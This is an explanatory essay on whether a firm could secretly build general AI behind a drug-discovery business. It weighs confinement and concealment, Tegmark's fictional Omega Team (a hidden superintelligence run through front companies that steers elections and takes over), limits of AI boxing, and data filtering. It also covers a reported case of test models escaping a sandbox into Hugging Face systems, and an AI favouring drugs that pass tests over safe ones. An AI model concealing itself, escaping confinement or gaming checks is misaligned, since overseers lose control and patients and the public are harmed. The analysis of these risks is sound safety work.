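# Could a company secretly build general AI behind an ordinary business such as drug discovery?

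## The scenario, its conditions and Tegmark's version of it

A general AI is one that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people can. Companies that try to build one are usually open about trying. They sell access to their models, advertise for staff and raise money from investors who want to see growth. Some writers on the future of AI have imagined a company that builds a general AI in secret behind a cover business, meaning a real commercial activity that accounts for the project's staff, spending and equipment.

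In the drug-discovery version, a company presents itself as an ordinary firm that uses machine learning to find medicines. It hires chemists, biologists and machine-learning researchers, pays for a lot of computing hardware, and earns money from the molecules it finds. A group inside the company has secretly built a general AI. The group gives the system only drug-discovery work, involving protein structures, chemical libraries and laboratory results. The system never browses the internet or deals with customers, and it may have no concept of elections, banks or rival companies. Outsiders see a fairly successful biotech firm. The people who run it hope that the AI has too little knowledge of the world to be dangerous, and that no outsider will investigate.

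No single author stands behind this version. It is a composite, and its best-known relative is a short story about a media company.

### Confinement and concealment

The drug-discovery company has two aims, confinement and concealment, and expects one business to provide both. Confinement means limiting what an AI can learn about the world and what it can do in it. Concealment means keeping outsiders from knowing that the AI exists or how capable it is. A developer can want either without the other. For example, a laboratory could announce a powerful system and let inspectors in, but still run it on machines with no network connection. A trading firm could secretly give a general AI full internet access and a brokerage account.

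Developers confine an AI because they fear it. If they cannot predict what it will try to do, or expect its goals to shift as it improves, they have a reason to keep it away from network connections, money and people it could persuade. Confinement does not require secrecy. If anything, the same fear is a reason to let outsiders check that the confinement works.

*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the reasons an AI company might hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capability rises very fast. The outcome it considers is systems that surpass people in every domain of interest, which is a higher bar than general AI. Managers might hide the explosion from rivals, who would race harder if they believed that the winner takes everything. They might fear theft, since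 a hostile state that stole a system able to do AI research could close the gap quickly. They might also fear that their own government would order a slowdown or take the company over, and a public panicking about lost jobs or catastrophe could push it to act. A government that wanted the system for national security would have its own reasons to keep it secret.

The same essay offers some guesses about why AI companies have not done this so far: founders like to build in public, a famous product attracts staff, and investors want to see users. A cover business only partly removes these disadvantages of secrecy. It gives recruits an employer they can name and investors a product they can value, but it gives investors no obvious reason to pay for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability at the time.

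Confining the AI and concealing the project also conflict. Concealment shuts out people who might notice that the confinement has failed, and a confined AI has fewer ways to earn the money needed to pay for the secrecy. Confinement does help concealment a little, because an AI that never contacts the outside world leaves fewer traces.

### What exactly is secret

An AI project can be secret in at least three ways. Outsiders may not know that the project exists. They may know that it exists but not that it has succeeded. Or they may know that a company has a very capable system but not what the company uses it for.

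A project's hiring, hardware and electricity use make its existence hard to hide. The drug-discovery company can admit to having an AI group, as long as its executives describe the group's work as narrower than it is. They then have to hide only what the group's model can do, and outsiders who cannot use the model have to guess. Outsiders also have to guess what an ordinary AI company's model can do when the company has trained it but not released it. The company's staff may already rely on that model every day. This is called internal deployment, which means a developer's use of an AI system in its own work, whether or not outsiders can use it.

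A company could hide how it uses the AI even if others knew the AI existed. Someone who buys a drug candidate or watches a cartoon sees the product but has little means of telling who or what designed it. Commentators could be quite sure that a company had a remarkable system and still not suspect that the company was also behind a dozen other firms.

The project's existence and its success are separate secrets, and different evidence can reveal each. An analyst can infer from a large power contract that a computing project exists, but can hardly tell whether it has worked. A run of improbably good products can reveal that it has, even when no employee has talked.

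### The Omega Team

Tegmark (2017) opens his book *Life 3.0* with the story of a company that keeps all this up for years. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. He presents the story as fiction, and the magazine excerpt, Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), ends with the question of whether anything remotely like it could happen.

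The company in the story makes its money from narrow AI, software that does one kind of task. Its chief executive has always wanted general AI, and he has handpicked a group of researchers, the Omega Team, to build it. Their colleagues see them as likeable dreamers who will always be decades from their goal, and indulge them because the work brings the firm prestige and occasionally a better algorithm. The team has cultivated this reputation because it is very close to succeeding. Its members keep quiet partly because they believe that somebody less idealistic will get there first if they do not. The chief executive has also warned them that powerful governments would go as far as kidnapping to shut them down or steal the code.

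Their system, Prometheus, is at first far worse than people at many things, such as social skills, but the team has worked hard to make it good at programming AI systems. This strategy comes from the mathematician Irving Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is a form of intellectual work. He concluded that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, leading to an intelligence explosion.

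The team launches Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning, while their families think they are on a corporate retreat. At first it is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI, but it makes up for this with speed. By ten it has built a second version of itself. By two in the afternoon, the fifth version far exceeds the team's benchmarks. That evening the tenth version starts earning money.

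The team first earns money through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where anonymous people do small tasks for pay, such as transcribing a recording or classifying an image. Prometheus can do about half of the task types acceptably. Instead of letting it do them directly, the team has it write a small single-purpose program for each type, then runs these programs on rented cloud servers in the names of invented workers. Each dollar of server time brings in more than two dollars, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day. This eightfold daily growth turns $16,000 into roughly $1 million in two days. Growth then stops because the team is running through the supply of tasks and cannot take more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention. However, it no longer has to ask the finance director for cash.

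When the team chooses its next business, its fear of Prometheus costs it money. The members decide against the stock market because new rules on derivatives limit what they could do and they expect to earn more from their own products. Tegmark adds in the book, but not in the magazine version, that trading on hacked inside information would draw unwanted attention. Computer games look much better, since the team estimates that $1 million of computing could produce a game that earns $250 million in a week. But a security specialist talks them out of it. A game is a complicated program that needs full access to the player's machine, and nobody on the team can fully understand such a program if Prometheus has written it, so it might contain something that lets Prometheus out. The team therefore gives up games and the rest of the software market, which is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

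The team takes elaborate precautions. The cluster that runs Prometheus has no internet connection, and its only output is messages and documents on a computer the team controls. The piecework programs run inside a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a computer, with almost nothing attached to it. For a transcription job, one audio file goes in and one text file comes out. The setup then wipes the memory and reinstalls the program, so nothing carries over to the next job.

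The team therefore wants a product that is valuable, purely digital and easy for people to inspect, and it chooses animated films. The members watch the first one on Sunday night, and the following Friday they open a media company that has no public link to them and claims to buy its films from independent producers. The company takes in $10 million a day after one month and over $100 million a day after three, a rate of more than $36 billion a year. When commentators begin to speculate that the company has strong AI, the team responds with spokespeople, cover stories and real screenwriters who have never heard of Prometheus.

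The team then sets up front companies. Some build data centres, whose staff believe they run ordinary cloud services. Others sell inventions such as batteries, solar panels and robots, and their engineers work from research reports they believe were written by colleagues at other sites. A Boston firm with a weight-loss drug and a Californian firm with a cancer drug also appear at this stage. Both drugs are in Phase II trials, the middle stage of testing in patients. The team later acquires trusted news channels, steers elections and eventually governs the planet through a humanitarian alliance.

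Tegmark's team never keeps the first of the three secrets, since everybody at the parent firm knows that the project exists. The team hides its success until the films do so well that rumours start, which it then has to fight. It hides its use of the AI longest, behind layers of ownership.

Tegmark's team restricts what Prometheus can do but hardly restricts what it can know, whereas the drug-discovery company relies on its AI knowing little about people. Prometheus has a local copy of much of the web, including Wikipedia, the Library of Congress and a good part of Twitter and Facebook. It later monitors the internet in real time to find news stories, which is hard to reconcile with its having no connection. Tegmark's team also would not have started with medicines, because it wanted a purely digital product to avoid slow manufacturing, and a drug has to be tested in laboratories and then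 in patients. A developer who picks drug discovery as a cover gives up a lot of speed in exchange for an AI that knows little about people.

### What the story takes for granted

Tegmark never states how many people are on the Omega Team, but they share one kitchenette for a weekend and watch a film together, which suggests dozens at most. None of them ever reveals the secret. By the end, thousands of other people work for the group. Nearly all of them believe a cover story, though the lawyers who hide the ownership of the front companies must know a fair amount.

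The hardware is a custom-built cluster that fills one vast room, and the parent firm apparently paid for it. Tegmark does not give the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. He does not give the number of chips either, so nobody can express the cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents (units equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip) and compare it with a modern data centre. After the first weekend, computing is hardly a constraint. Animating a feature film, for example, costs most of one day's piecework profit.

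Speed matters more than either of these. If Prometheus had needed five years to get from its first version to its tenth, the team would have had to explain five years of salaries, resignations and hardware orders, and other companies would have had that long to catch up. Tegmark acknowledges that competitors could have caught up if the takeoff had dragged on for decades, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. Tegmark also calls the likelihood of a fast takeoff a major controversy and spends part of the book on slower ones.

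Hanson is not persuaded that the fast kind, an intelligence explosion inside a single project (or "foom" in slang), deserves much weight. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* describes the typical case, in which one AI and its supporting team, both tiny on a global scale, are alone in finding a big innovation in the system's architecture. Hanson complains that Tegmark's book assumes such an innovation and barely argues for it. The Omega story requires a simple, undiscovered design that makes a computer better at thinking in general before it is good at anything in particular. After that, modest data and hardware are enough for any skill. Tegmark's threshold is an intelligence that could, given time and resources, reach any goal as well as any other intelligent entity, which is much more demanding than general AI in the sense of skilled human work.

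Hanson points out that people do not learn in the way the story requires. Students mostly pick up specific skills, and they struggle to apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. Technology has mostly advanced in small steps, with the leading team only modestly ahead. The nearest precedent he can think of is the appearance of human language and culture, after which people took roughly a million years to take over. He accepts that a team which grew fast enough could stay ahead, but replies that this leaves open how likely such growth is. His reply seems right, because Tegmark shows what would follow from an intelligence explosion over a weekend, and a reader who doubts that one could happen that fast learns little from the rest of the story about whether the plan could work.

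Leonardo Impett, who reviewed the book for New Left Review, makes the complaint more bluntly, saying that Tegmark argues in broad terms that superintelligence is likely but ignores the practical difficulty of building it. Impett adds that many AI researchers would question whether a machine without a body can learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter. This second objection is weaker now that language models have learned a great deal from text. The first still holds, and it applies directly to a firm that hopes to build superintelligence with a small staff.

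The drug-discovery company could build its general AI slowly, without an intelligence explosion, and use it for chemistry for years. But it would have to keep the secret that whole time, and would gain less from it if competitors publicly reached the same capability in the meantime.

### Six conditions

For the drug-discovery version to work, all of these have to hold:

1. A modest organisation can build a general AI.
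2. The people who know about it stay silent.
3. Its equipment passes as ordinary for the cover business.
4. The business earns enough to pay for the project.
5. The AI is still useful under confinement.
6. Its results do not give it away.

Tegmark largely assumes that his team meets the first four conditions. The team meets the fifth only by staying out of the software market. It nearly fails the sixth, which it meets only by running a disinformation campaign.

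Outside fiction, even the first condition is in doubt. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* uses what its author admits is naive extrapolation to estimate the cost of an intelligence explosion at between $70 million and $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. A modest organisation can raise $70 million but not $10 billion. A commenter under the essay expects any sudden gains to go to the largest actors, and expects cheap models that do much of the same work to hold down the value of a slightly better one. If so, conditions 1 and 4 are both doubtful.

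The essay lists further objections to secrecy, most of which match a condition on the list. Leaks become more likely as more people know and as the stakes rise. Computing and energy use on this scale are hard to hide, and capital is easier to raise in public. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out anyway. One objection also counts against confinement, since a developer may need contact with many customers to train a powerful model. The author considers all of these objections reasonable but none decisive, and calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

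That verdict is about AI companies that already have the researchers, data centres and investors. A drug company would have to acquire them first, but fewer people would be watching it for signs of general AI.

Even if each condition looks fairly likely, the combination may not be. Suppose that each has a 70 percent chance of holding and that the six are independent, so that news about one tells nobody anything about the others. The chance that all six hold is then

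0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.118,

or about 12 percent. With 90 percent for each condition the answer is 53 percent, and with 50 percent for each it is under 2. To make the whole scenario as likely as a coin toss, each condition would need a probability of about 89 percent.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the chance of any of the six conditions. The assumption that they are independent is certainly wrong. If some discovery made general AI cheap to build, the company would need fewer people, fewer chips and less revenue, so the first four conditions would tend to hold or fail together. If the first condition has a 70 percent chance and each later one has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all six is 0.7 × 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, more than three times the first answer.

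Other connections between the conditions work against the company. The more useful the AI is, the harder its results are to pass off as luck or good chemistry, and tighter confinement probably means less income. If six conditions each have a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from zero to 70 percent. It can't exceed the chance of the least likely condition, and it could be zero if the conditions conflict badly enough.

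Calculations like this are also easy to abuse, because anyone can make a scenario look hopeless by splitting it into more steps. The list also leaves out other ways the plan could succeed. A rich founder might fund the work if the business can't. An employee might reveal the secret and have the claim dismissed as more AI hype, which the essay's author thinks quite possible. The 12 percent is therefore not a forecast, and the list is more useful for finding where the plan would fail. Condition 5 is the least familiar. Tegmark's team never tried to keep Prometheus ignorant, so his story doesn't indicate whether a system trained only on data about molecules would be a general AI.

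## Whether drug design could limit what a general AI learns

A developer can confine an AI by isolating it, for example on a computer with no network connection, which limits what it can do no matter what it knows. The developer can also restrict what the AI learns, so that it can think of fewer things to do. Tegmark's team relied on isolation. The drug-discovery company wants to use both methods, and hopes its business is narrow enough to limit what the AI learns. That depends on how much of the business it hands to the AI.

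### From ranked molecules to regulatory filings

Suppose the AI's only job at first is to find small molecules that bind to a protein involved in a disease. It receives the protein's three-dimensional structure and a library of a billion molecules, and returns the hundred that it predicts will bind best, in order. Chemists make the top few, measure how tightly they bind and feed the measurements back to the AI. The AI has to learn a lot about how atoms attract and repel each other and how proteins bend, but it can do this job without learning that the protein comes from an animal, or that animals exist.

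Even drug design carries a little information about people. The company picks proteins for diseases that someone will pay to treat, so its choices favour the illnesses of rich countries. A system might infer something from that pattern, but only if it already knew some economics.

A molecule can bind perfectly to its target and still poison the patient, so the company next asks for predictions of toxicity, which require the AI to learn about the body. The liver turns some harmless molecules into harmful ones, and a dose that rats tolerate can injure people. Patients may be old or pregnant, and many take other medicines. Grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme that breaks down many drugs, so the safe dose can depend on what a patient eats or drinks. The AI also has to learn how much harm people will accept, since they tolerate side effects from a cancer drug that they would not tolerate from a headache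 pill.

To design a clinical trial, the AI has to learn about human minds, including how people fool themselves and each other. Researchers compare a new drug with a placebo because patients who expect to improve often report that they have. They also don't tell the doctors which patients are getting the drug, since a doctor who wants it to work may record improvement that isn't there. Some patients stop taking the pills and don't admit it. Others drop out because the drug makes them feel ill, which makes the results look better than they should.

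To recruit patients, the AI has to learn more about society, including where people with the disease live, which hospitals treat them, how far they will travel and why some refuse to take part. If the company lets it test different letters and keep the ones that bring in more volunteers, it also learns to persuade sick people to take a risk.

The last job is writing the application to the regulator, which can run to many thousands of pages. To do this well, the AI has to know the law, what rival companies have claimed for their drugs, and what made officials doubt earlier applications. By this point it knows about governments and companies, and it writes long arguments to persuade sceptical officials.

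The company could stop using the AI after any of these steps and leave the rest to its staff. If it stops after the first, the AI knows almost nothing about people, but the company hardly needs it to be general. The later steps need something like a general AI, but by doing them the AI learns most of what the company wanted to keep from it.

### Drexler's proposal

One solution would be to build a system that can learn anything but has so far learned very little. K. Eric Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), published at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how developers might do this. Drexler assumes that AI systems can already build better AI systems, that nobody understands how they work internally, and that commercial pressure ensures people will use them before anyone has solved the safety problem.

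Drexler treats AI improvement as an operation that takes two systems and a measure of success:

Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI to score better on the metric. If the metric measures intelligence, the result is a smarter system. Drexler would instead favor smaller systems, as long as they can still learn a wide range of subjects when taught. The "MDL" in his title stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest description that fully specifies something. Anything a system doesn't need for learning makes its description longer, so the process tends to remove it.

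Vocabulary would be dropped early, since it takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach again. Most of history and biology would be dropped too, as would any detailed plan for acting on the outside world, because such a plan has to contain facts about the world, and those facts don't help with learning in general. Drexler compares this to infants, who can learn any language but start out knowing no words.

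The developers then teach copies of this empty learner. They control and record everything each copy receives, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. One copy might learn only theorem proving and another only aircraft design. After every task the developers can restore the copy to a saved state so that it keeps nothing it learned from the task, much as Tegmark's team did with its piecework programs.

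Narrow specialists solve only parts of problems, so Drexler would link several of them. In his engineering example, one program chats and sketches with users but does no engineering. Another translates the result into a formal physical description for the programs that generate and test designs, so those programs never need human language. A catalogue stores the good designs.

A drug company could copy this layout. The system that ranks molecules would stay at the first step, a second system would learn about livers, and only a third would learn about patients. This is much better than giving one AI all the jobs, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because the system that recruits patients and writes to regulators would still have to understand people. Drexler warns that someone could assemble a dangerous system out of safe components. He also concedes that it can be very hard to judge what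 a system could infer from everyday knowledge, and that the reasoning used to design a circuit shades into the reasoning used to plan a strategy.

A company that wants never to have a dangerous AI faces a further difficulty. Before the distillation can begin, the company must have a base AI that can already improve AI systems, and nothing in the procedure limits what that AI knows. Drexler proposes starting from an earlier saved version that is capable enough but not yet a threat. This works only if such a version exists and the developers can recognise it.

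Drexler thought that his separation of learning from knowledge matched ordinary machine learning, in which a short program starts with no knowledge and learns from data. The program is still short today, but an untrained language model is useless, and much of its later ability to learn a new task from a few examples comes from the text it was trained on. Nobody knows whether it is possible to build the kind of learner Drexler described, which is small and very capable but has no prior knowledge.

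### An AI barred from modelling people

A more modest idea is to let the AI learn plenty about the physical world but keep it from thinking about minds. Arbital, a reference site on AI safety, calls such a system a "behaviorist genie". "Genie" means an AI that carries out orders, and "behaviorist" refers to the psychologists who refused to discuss people's inner mental states. This AI would understand materials and machines but could represent people only in some crude, restricted way. It would then have trouble manipulating its users. It would also avoid the risk that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be conscious. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists a related problem called epistemic exclusion, which is how to build an AI that never learns about one chosen thing, no matter what else it learns.

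In an online conversation in September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about how far limits like these could go. Yudkowsky is among the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Even so, he gave some support to such limits. He thought engineering was a less dangerous subject for a superintelligence than human psychology or AI programming, though still deadly. If a safety method ever worked, he expected it to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about subjects it didn't need.

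Ngo was more hopeful. He imagined a mind that understands mathematics, and perhaps some other sciences, better than any person but understands little else. He argued that evolution did very little to adapt human brains for science and much more to adapt them for competing with other people. An AI might therefore match Einstein at science well before it became comparably good at seizing power.

Yudkowsky replied that the two abilities have more in common than they seem to. People prove theorems with the same reasoning that they once used to chip stone axes and deal with their neighbours. He compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky writes that a general AI has no separate parts for thinking about cars and about planes, so a developer can't make one strong and leave the other weak.

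The car comparison is convincing about skills but much less so about facts. Someone who drives well in Ohio still doesn't know the streets of Lagos. An AI could be excellent at ranking molecules and not know that its company has a chief executive, because nothing in its data mentions one. If Yudkowsky is right, though, it would learn about people quickly once it had the chance, and the company's protection would again depend on the wall.

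### The case for confinement and the replies

The best argument for keeping an AI ignorant is that it needs facts to make plans. It can't bribe a technician if it doesn't know about technicians or money, and it can't copy itself to another company's servers if it doesn't know what a network is. It might still have goals its owners don't share, but it would be bad at achieving them.

The second argument is that the owners can check the output before they use it. For the molecule-ranking job, the output is tiny. Picking one molecule out of a billion conveys about 30 bits of information, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion, so a ranked list of a hundred conveys about 3,000 bits, or as much as 400 characters of ordinary text. Such a list leaves very little room for a hidden message or a program, whereas a regulatory filing has room for almost anything. Chemists can also make each molecule on the list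 and test it in cells, then in animals, before any patient takes it.

But a small output can have large effects. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an article on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a developer could make an AI harmless by burying the computer in concrete, but the AI would then be useless too. The developer wants inventions, and an invention changes the world when somebody builds it. Even if the AI may speak to only one employee, it can act through her if she carries out steps that she doesn't fully understand. The article also argues that people couldn't verify a superintelligence's invention, any more than they could vouch for a machine from a hostile and more advanced civilisation.

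For medicines this second claim seems too strong. Doctors don't need to understand a drug to find out whether it helps, and they have used some drugs for decades without knowing exactly how they work. Trials test what the molecule does, whoever designed it. What trials can't do is rule out rare or slow harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people take it in trials, the chance that none of them dies of it is

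(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74,

so the trials would miss the problem about three times out of four. They would nearly always miss a harm that takes ten years to appear.

An AI trained only to predict binding could suggest a harmful molecule that passes toxicity tests only by accident, as human chemists sometimes do. An AI that had also learned to predict the tests' results would be able to predict which harms they miss, and might favour molecules that pass the tests over molecules that are safe. This wouldn't require malice, because a company that rewards the AI for passing tests encourages it to make that choice. As the AI learns more of the pipeline, the company can rely less on the checks that the AI has learned to predict.

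The article's other reply is that AI companies no longer try very hard to isolate their systems, because a system that can read a customer's email and browse the web earns more. A cautious developer would also fear losing to a less cautious one. The drug company is partly protected from these pressures, since it has no customers who want its AI to do such tasks. It would still be tempted to loosen the isolation whenever a trial ran late and the AI could have helped.

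Isolation can also fail when developers intend to maintain it. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, models under test got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, one outside expert said that such tests belong on machines with no internet connection at all, and another thought that OpenAI had perhaps been a little sloppy. Neither view proves that a fully disconnected system would escape. But those models had already learned a lot about computer networks, and a company that starts from a modern general model would be confining a model with similar knowledge.

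### How today's general models learn about the world

Developers first train a modern language model to predict an enormous amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions, and only then give it a specific task. By the time somebody asks it to rank molecules, it has already learned about elections and banks, and probably about AI companies too. A drug company that gave such a model only drug work would limit what it does without removing that knowledge.

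This breadth also makes the models useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose models as valuable because they develop wide knowledge and many abilities from their training data. Developers remove only a little of that data before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for duplicates, personal details and sexual content, which together leave in nearly all material about human affairs.

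A few researchers have tried withholding much more. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model only on English text from 1700 to 1913, to exclude information about the world wars and computers. The model has 7.24 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 54 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scored 43 percent on a test of easy school science, against 77 percent for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. On a test that involves choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it scored 36 percent and the modern model scored 66 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either test.

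These results don't isolate the effect of missing knowledge, because the 1913 model also had far less text to learn from and the tests use modern language. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, it did better than the 1913 model, scoring 56 percent on the science test and 50 percent on the everyday scenes. More old text and a larger model seem to help, so the lack of text from the past century may matter less than the small amount of text overall.

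Keeping later information out of the training text was also difficult. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their scanned books, but say it is still hard to eliminate every leak. They report that the model talkie could name the American president in 1936, although its training text was supposed to stop at the end of 1930.

Both models also learned a great deal about people. The 1913 training text includes parliamentary debates, novels and criminal trials, from which a model could learn a lot about lying and persuasion. These projects withheld recent history, whereas the drug company would have to withhold information about society and still get general intelligence from molecular data. None of today's general language models learned that way. Molecular data might contain enough structure to teach general reasoning, but the success of models trained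 on broad text is no reason to expect that it does.

### Removing one subject and removing the world

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiments. They tested whether a developer could keep a language model from learning about dangerous biology, and whether that ignorance would last if somebody later tried to teach the model. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only how they filtered the text.

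The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which another language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase. A less strict version used a second program to review the flagged documents in the final phase and restore those flagged by mistake. This review took less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

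On a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance at questions about the unwanted biology. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of it, over 10,000 steps. The filtering still limited what the models learned, and its effect lasted more than ten times as long as that of suppressing the knowledge after training. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a huge amount of additional training. It is about 1/1,800 of the text on which each model had already been trained.

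However, a filtered model answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. This matters more for the drug company than the resistance to retraining, because trial design and regulatory work involve reading documents, and a capable AI that knew nothing about hospitals could learn about them from the first hospital report it had to read. Drexler's practice of restoring a saved state after each task would stop the knowledge from building up, but the AI would still have it until the task ended.

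Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, came closer to the company's own field by removing medicine from the training data and keeping biology. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered out single words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a far weaker effect, equivalent to dividing the computing by about 30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and weren't noticeably worse at biology. So developers can separate two closely related subjects, at least in small models. But a drug company would still need some of the removed material, since medicine includes toxicity and clinical trials.

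Both experiments removed one subject from what a model learned and kept the rest, whereas the drug company needs to keep one subject and remove the rest. A word list can find dangerous biology because most documents don't mention it, and over 91 percent of O'Brien and colleagues' main training documents passed untouched. But almost every document contains traces of people and institutions. A chemistry paper has authors, a university and a funder, and it may mention which patients the work is meant to help. A filter strict enough to remove all this would leave little except formulas and measurements, and the company would be back to training on molecules alone.

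Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98 percent of the unwanted material, but only 44 percent of what it removed was unwanted. The 2 percent it missed may matter, since models can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

A model can also work out facts that were left out of its training text. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337", leaving out every known city within 2,000 kilometres. The model could then often say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about its food. It was unreliable at this and at similar tasks, though GPT-4 did better. However, GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris was. An AI that had never read about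 cities could infer a location from distances, but not the city's name or food, for the same reason that Drexler's empty learner can't guess the words of Chinese.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, but works badly for tendencies, such as a readiness to write abusive text or go along with harmful requests. They base this partly on other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes left models easier to trick. The company fears what its AI might be inclined to do as well as what it might know, so if they are right, it has another reason not to rely too heavily on filtering.

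### Why not use a specialised model?

If the company wants only ranked molecules, it doesn't need a general AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on biological data and has no knowledge of politics or persuasion. The company could build a specialised model like this openly, and wouldn't need to filter the training data to keep such knowledge out.

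A general AI would have to do something that specialised models can't. It might read the whole medical literature and find that a failed heart drug could treat a different disease. It might judge which projects to drop, or plan the next year of experiments. These tasks all need broad knowledge, so an AI that could do them would not have the limited knowledge that was supposed to make it safe.

The company could also use its general AI to build better specialised models, then use only those for the drug work. This is probably the most sensible version of the plan, because the narrow models would be easy to check and would look normal in a biotech firm. But the hidden AI would then be doing AI research instead of drug discovery. Yudkowsky ranked AI research, along with human psychology, among the subjects more dangerous than engineering, and it requires knowledge of computers and software that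 has nothing to do with molecules.

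## Whether drug discovery would pay for the secret

Someone has to pay to build the AI, whatever work the company gives it. The essay *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* puts the cost of an intelligence explosion at $10 billion to $100 billion in its main estimate. A slower route to general AI might cost less, but computing would still be much of the cost, and an ordinary biotech firm doesn't spend billions on computers. The money could come from drugs or from investors who hope for drugs. Two real companies show how different these sources are.

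### Isomorphic and Insilico

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spun Isomorphic Labs out of Google DeepMind in 2021 to design medicines with successors to AlphaFold. Demis Hassabis runs both companies. On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised another $5 billion. That brought the total to $7.7 billion over three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), with $7.1 billion of it raised in 2026. Jensen's *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (2026) reports that the two 2026 rounds were the largest in biotech that year.

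Isomorphic Labs has not yet tested a drug in humans. Its reported valuation is $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. That is more than the valuation of Biogen, which sells billions of dollars' worth of drugs a year. Isomorphic declined to comment on the figure. It has just over 350 staff, according to Rallies' *Isomorphic Labs’ $2.1B Series B Boosts AI Drug Pipeline Toward 2026 Trials*. The company names Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson as partners, and Robinson (2026), in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*, adds a fourth large drugmaker, MSD.

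In July 2025, Nolan (2025) called Isomorphic "secretive" in Fortune and reported that it was getting ready for human trials. Sixteen months later, Isomorphic was still describing preclinical results, which come before any human trial, and investors had given it $7.1 billion while they waited.

Nothing suggests that Isomorphic is hiding a general AI, and its parent company builds general models openly. But its example shows that drug discovery would make a very good cover. Outsiders think it normal for a drug company to hire leading machine-learning researchers, raise billions of dollars, keep quiet about its work and go five years without a product.

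Insilico Medicine is much smaller, and easier to inspect because its shares trade in Hong Kong. Gordon (2026), in *AI drug startup Insilico Medicine launches an AI ‘gym’*, reports that the company raised $295 million when it went public in December 2025. InSilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists 333 employees and consultants, revenue of $106.3 million for the half-year and a profit of $35.5 million. Upfront payments from new deals drove most of the revenue growth. Such payments are an unreliable source of income, and *Insilico Medicine Reports $56.2M Revenue in 2025 Amid Strategic Pipeline Buildout* records that revenue fell by 34.5 percent in 2025.

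Insilico also has one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. In a Phase IIa trial, an early test of whether a drug works, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more after treatment than before, while patients on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. A Phase III trial, the large and expensive kind that regulators usually want before approval, began in China in July 2026. Insilico, founded in 2014, took twelve years to reach this stage.

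Even a general AI would not look entirely out of place at Insilico. The company now sells a service, the "gym" of Gordon's title, that trains general language models to do chemistry and biology, and it says it is working toward "pharmaceutical superintelligence". Its founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Gordon that general models without this training "fail miserably" at scientific tests, and that the trained ones still fall short of the best specialised models. Their advantage is that one model can do many jobs. An outsider who learned that a drug company was training large language models would have little evidence that it was secretly building general AI, unless the models were enormous.

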